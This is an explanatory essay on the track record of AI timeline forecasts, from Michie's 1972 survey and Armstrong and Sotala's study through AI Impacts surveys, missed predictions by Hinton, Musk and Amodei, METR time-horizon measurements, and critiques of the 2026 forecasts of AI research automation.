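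The largest group was therefore the most pessimistic one, in a period people remember for wild optimism. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer was 50 years, while most later surveys had medians of 30 to 40. The 50-year figure is rough because respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so someone who expected 35 years may have chosen 50.

The fifty years from 1972 ended in 2022, and nearly six in ten of Michie's respondents have turned out to be too optimistic, but only about a quarter were as optimistic as Simon and Minsky. Grace counts 63 answers, not 67, and notes that the best-known collection of AI forecasts has only eleven others from before 1980. Those eleven were mostly public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than survey answers.

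### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this old joke about the field. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster assigned a 50 percent chance.

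There is some truth in the joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 predicted human-level AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 others. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, had little support. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of it.

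Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI, but this rests on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their data had no column for expertise. The one they used recorded how a forecaster arrived at the date, and it apparently separated experts who gave no reasons from experts who did. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks were each in both groups, and the "experts" included Brad Darrach, the Life reporter. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and said that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had made their data public. By then they had already repeated the comparison in a second paper.

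Armstrong sorted the forecasts again, this time by who had made them:

| Forecasters | Said 10 to 25 years | Said more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people who work on general intelligence expect it soonest, although the data is very thin. They may know something that others don't, or optimists may be more likely to choose that work.

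Muehlhauser objects that the sample is too narrow to support any conclusions. In the edited version he examined, about 70 percent of the 65 forecasts came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by futurists who mostly knew one another from 1990s mailing lists, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. One of MIRI's founders belonged to that circle of futurists. People from the machine-learning community might have found quite different forecasts if they had done the search.

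Armstrong and Sotala had a better reason for distrust, which doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts do well at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on. A weather forecaster can check a prediction the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years may have to wait that long to find out if they were right. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that takes only work and money, which people can schedule fairly well, from progress that takes a new idea. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the second kind, and thought it probably wouldn't be solved soon because it had gone unsolved for so long. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved.

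### How far the expected date has moved since 2016

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a higher standard than human-level AI because it covers physical work and cost. They asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. They had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, after a similar survey in 2016. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists another survey from 2024, with the results "coming soon".

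| Survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Wait | Even chance of machines doing every occupation | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |

If human-level AI were always 20 years away, the expected date would move one year later every year. I. J. Good's date moved later even faster. In these surveys, the expected date for AI to do every task moved earlier, by one year between 2016 and 2022 and then by 13 years in a single year. That is 14 years in seven, or two years for each year elapsed. At that rate, the expected date and the current date would coincide in 2031. But nearly all of the change came in the year when ChatGPT appeared, and one year's change is a poor basis for extrapolating.

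The forecast date for machines that could do every occupation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, and then 48 years earlier in 2023. Occupations consist of tasks, so this date should be close to the one for machines that could do every task, but in 2023 the two were about 70 years apart. The phrasing of the question also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some people in which year the chance would reach 50 percent, and asked others for the chance by a given year. In 2023, the first group expected to wait 17 years for machines that could do every task, and the second expected to wait 34. These surveys can show a change of mood, but their dates aren't reliable to within a decade.

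A newer panel includes economists, policy researchers and people from industry as well as AI scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views from April and May 2026. The institute defines artificial general intelligence in terms of non-physical work only. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists and, assuming that happens, even odds that it would happen by 2050. "Superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting other events, put that date at 2047. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' even-odds date to somewhere in the late 2050s.

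In some surveys from the early 2010s, the median forecast for human-level AI was also in the 2040s. The typical expert hasn't predicted every few years that it was close, and in the spring of 2026 still didn't expect it soon. The forecasts that it will arrive in 2027 come from a much smaller group.

### What an expert's "soon" is worth

A little arithmetic shows what we can and can't infer from past failures about a new forecast. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and then an expert predicts that it will.

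Suppose human-level AI is about to arrive in 10 out of 100 situations like this one. If experts say "soon" 90 percent of the time whether or not it's true, they say it in 9 of those 10 situations and in 81 of the other 90. So when they say it, the chance that it's true is 9 in 90, or 10 percent, the same as it was before they spoke.

Now suppose experts say "soon" 90 percent of the time when it's true and 30 percent of the time when it's false. They say it in 9 of the 10 cases where it's true and 27 of the 90 where it's false, so they're right in 9 of the 36 cases where they say it, or 25 percent. The listener started with odds of 1 to 9. Experts are three times as likely to say "soon" when it's true as when it's false, so the odds become 3 to 9, which is the same 25 percent.

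Past failures are evidence only about false alarms. In Michie's survey, 27 percent of respondents wrongly said human-level AI would arrive "within 20 years," which suggests that 30 percent is a reasonable false-alarm rate for an individual expert. But human-level AI has never arrived, so nobody knows how often experts would foresee it. They have missed smaller advances. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that machines might need another ten years to beat the top players, but AlphaGo beat one of them in 2016.

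| Say "soon" when it's true | Say "soon" when it's false | Chance after "soon" | Chance after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 30% | 25% | 2% |
| 50% | 30% | 16% | 7% |

A bad record can make an expert's "soon" uninformative, which leaves the listener at their starting estimate of 10 percent. It can't lower that estimate unless experts say "soon" more often when it's false than when it's true. And if experts often fail to notice what is coming, a listener shouldn't be very reassured when they say "not soon".

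Several experts' forecasts count as separate evidence only if the experts reached their views independently. If they did, two experts who each triple the odds would together raise them from 1:9 to 9:9, or from 10 to 50 percent. But people who forecast AI mostly read the same reports and one another's blogs.

### Recent predictions that came true late or not at all

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that machines would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic had over 50 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He had made the same mistake as some builders of medical expert systems, who treated one part of a doctor's work as the whole job.

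Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis the next year. When Tesla started a robotaxi service in June 2025, it had a few cars in one city, with an employee in the passenger seat of each. Waymo was already running taxis with nobody at the wheel, so Musk was right that cars would drive themselves, but very wrong about how soon it would happen and how quickly Tesla would progress.

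Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. People still dispute whether he was right. In October 2025 he said that the 90 percent was true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Critics answered that he had seemed to be talking about code in general. Google had put its own share at more than 30 percent that April. The figure for a single company also depends on whether one counts the many short scripts that programmers now have AI write, use once and throw away. For the software industry as a whole, the forecast was wrong on its date. It was much closer for Anthropic, but it isn't very hard to predict what one's own staff will be doing in six months.

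Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI", roughly a system better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, will arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but argues that it is vague, lacks intermediate milestones, and probably won't come true.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, did include milestones. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work and found that measured progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. They later raised this to about 75 percent. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-center construction. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the forecasters themselves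 estimated that this speedup was only 17 percent of what they had predicted. A reply to the post pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. All of these figures may be correct, but they vary so much that 65 percent is a less useful summary than it looks.

### Recent predictions that progress overtook

Forecasters have been too cautious as well. METR measures a model's "time horizon" by giving it tasks that human experts have also done. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours.

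In January 2026, the best measured time horizon on software tasks was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting 24 to be on the safe side. Then Anthropic released a model that scored about 12 hours. By March 5, seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra thought it was much too conservative. The 12-hour measurement was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model.

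The Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated the pace of AI progress more than once. In the spring of 2026, its median expert expected the best time horizon at a stricter standard, 80 percent success, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of December. A model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports an earlier case, in which the median expert expected AI to solve 33 percent of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. Shortly after that survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of the problems. Later sets may be harder, so that score doesn't quite prove the forecast was too low.

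The biggest surprise was in mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey that asked experts for the chance of this happening by 2040. A quarter of them gave it 81 percent and another quarter only 30 percent.

Recent forecasts have missed in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in August 2025 that he had thought a horizon of eight hours plausible by then, but it hadn't been reached. The following year, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that its author had guessed too low. He had expected horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and they turned out to be about twenty times as long. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast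 how AI will progress in 2026* reported mixed results from a forecasting survey for 2025 that the project had helped to run. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care.

Hinton, Musk and Amodei made predictions about a profession, traffic and an industry, where a machine has to deal with customers, laws and the unusual cases that make up much of the work. Progress beat forecasts mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check. These examples aren't a fair sample, since people remember the striking errors in both directions. Still, they suggest asking whether a new forecast is about solving checkable problems or handling practical work, though human-level AI requires both.

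### What the forecasts of 2026 rest on

In 1957 Simon had a few working programs and his own judgment about what would follow. Forecasters now have years of measurements.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, forecasts the arrival of an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave even odds that such a system would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

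Their main reason was a report by METR, which had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then extended several trends:

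| What they extended | When it reaches the research AI |
|---|---|
| Improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| How much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

OpenAI published its own figures eight days later in "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier". In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

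OpenAI also released the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This is much better evidence than the founders of AI had. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, studied five well-known cases and concluded that forecasts from explicit models do better than those from expert judgment. They also warned that the Dartmouth researchers turned out to be much less reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider, even though they should have been more reliable by every reasonable standard of the time.

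### Where extending these trends could repeat the old mistake

Forecasters were already extrapolating from trends in the 1980s, when Hans Moravec extended the growth of computing power until it matched his estimate for the brain. Armstrong and Sotala pointed out that such a forecast works only if more computing power is all that's missing, and that forecasters often don't show this. Getting from a measured trend to a forecast of human-level AI still depends mostly on judgment.

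Time horizons are a good example. Forecasters who use them to predict when AI will take over a company's programming have to decide how long a horizon that requires. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his requirement from three years of human work to one because a new model impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by more than six months. Together with new measurements, it helped to move his forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed "huge weaknesses" in this method, including that it isn't clear whether any horizon would be long enough.

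That doubt is the first-step fallacy again, in a testable form. When Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November, they added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like fixing a program, because it can take months to find out whether the choice was good. The forecasts of 2027 may be about right if judgment improves as fast as programming has, but if it improves much more slowly, they could be off by years even though every graph was accurate.

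Forecasters can also mistake a one-time jump in progress for a lasting acceleration. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of saved-up research all at once. If a factory stands idle for two years and then works off its backlog in six months, its output in those months is a poor guide to next year's. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks anyone who sees a lasting acceleration should have to rule it out.

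The blogger nostalgebraist makes a similar point about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it began training them to reason with reinforcement learning. Nobody credited AI assistants for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models began improving faster in a similar way in late 2025, so this may be the same gain a year later rather than a sign that AI is speeding up its own development.

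Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability, because models with similar loss can differ in what they can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability, mostly because o3 had more reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Recently, the reverse happened, with OpenAI's loss breaking from its trend while two broad measures of capability did not, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note. METR suggests, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

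Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. People's estimates of their own speed are also unreliable. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when they had been 19 percent slower. The tools are far better now, but people may be no better at judging the effect. OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over, so its 46 percent figure could rise simply because they have learned what the agents are good at.

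The four dates in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also look more independent than they are, since most of them start from data about one company. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speedup as large as 1.7 by November. Since the new estimate was so unlikely under the model, the model probably left something out, but the update reaches no strong conclusions about what. The earliest of the four dates nevertheless comes from the same model, restricted to the runs that matched the new estimate.

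Still, people who forecast from trends get quick feedback on some of their mistakes, which Armstrong and Sotala thought AI forecasters lacked. Cotra learned of her mistake in seven weeks, while Good had to wait until 1978 to see that his 1962 forecast had failed. But the quick feedback is only about the trends themselves. Until a machine that can replace the best researchers arrives, or the forecast date passes, nobody can check whether a longer horizon or a lower loss leads to one. For the forecasts of November 2026, that date is the end of 2027.
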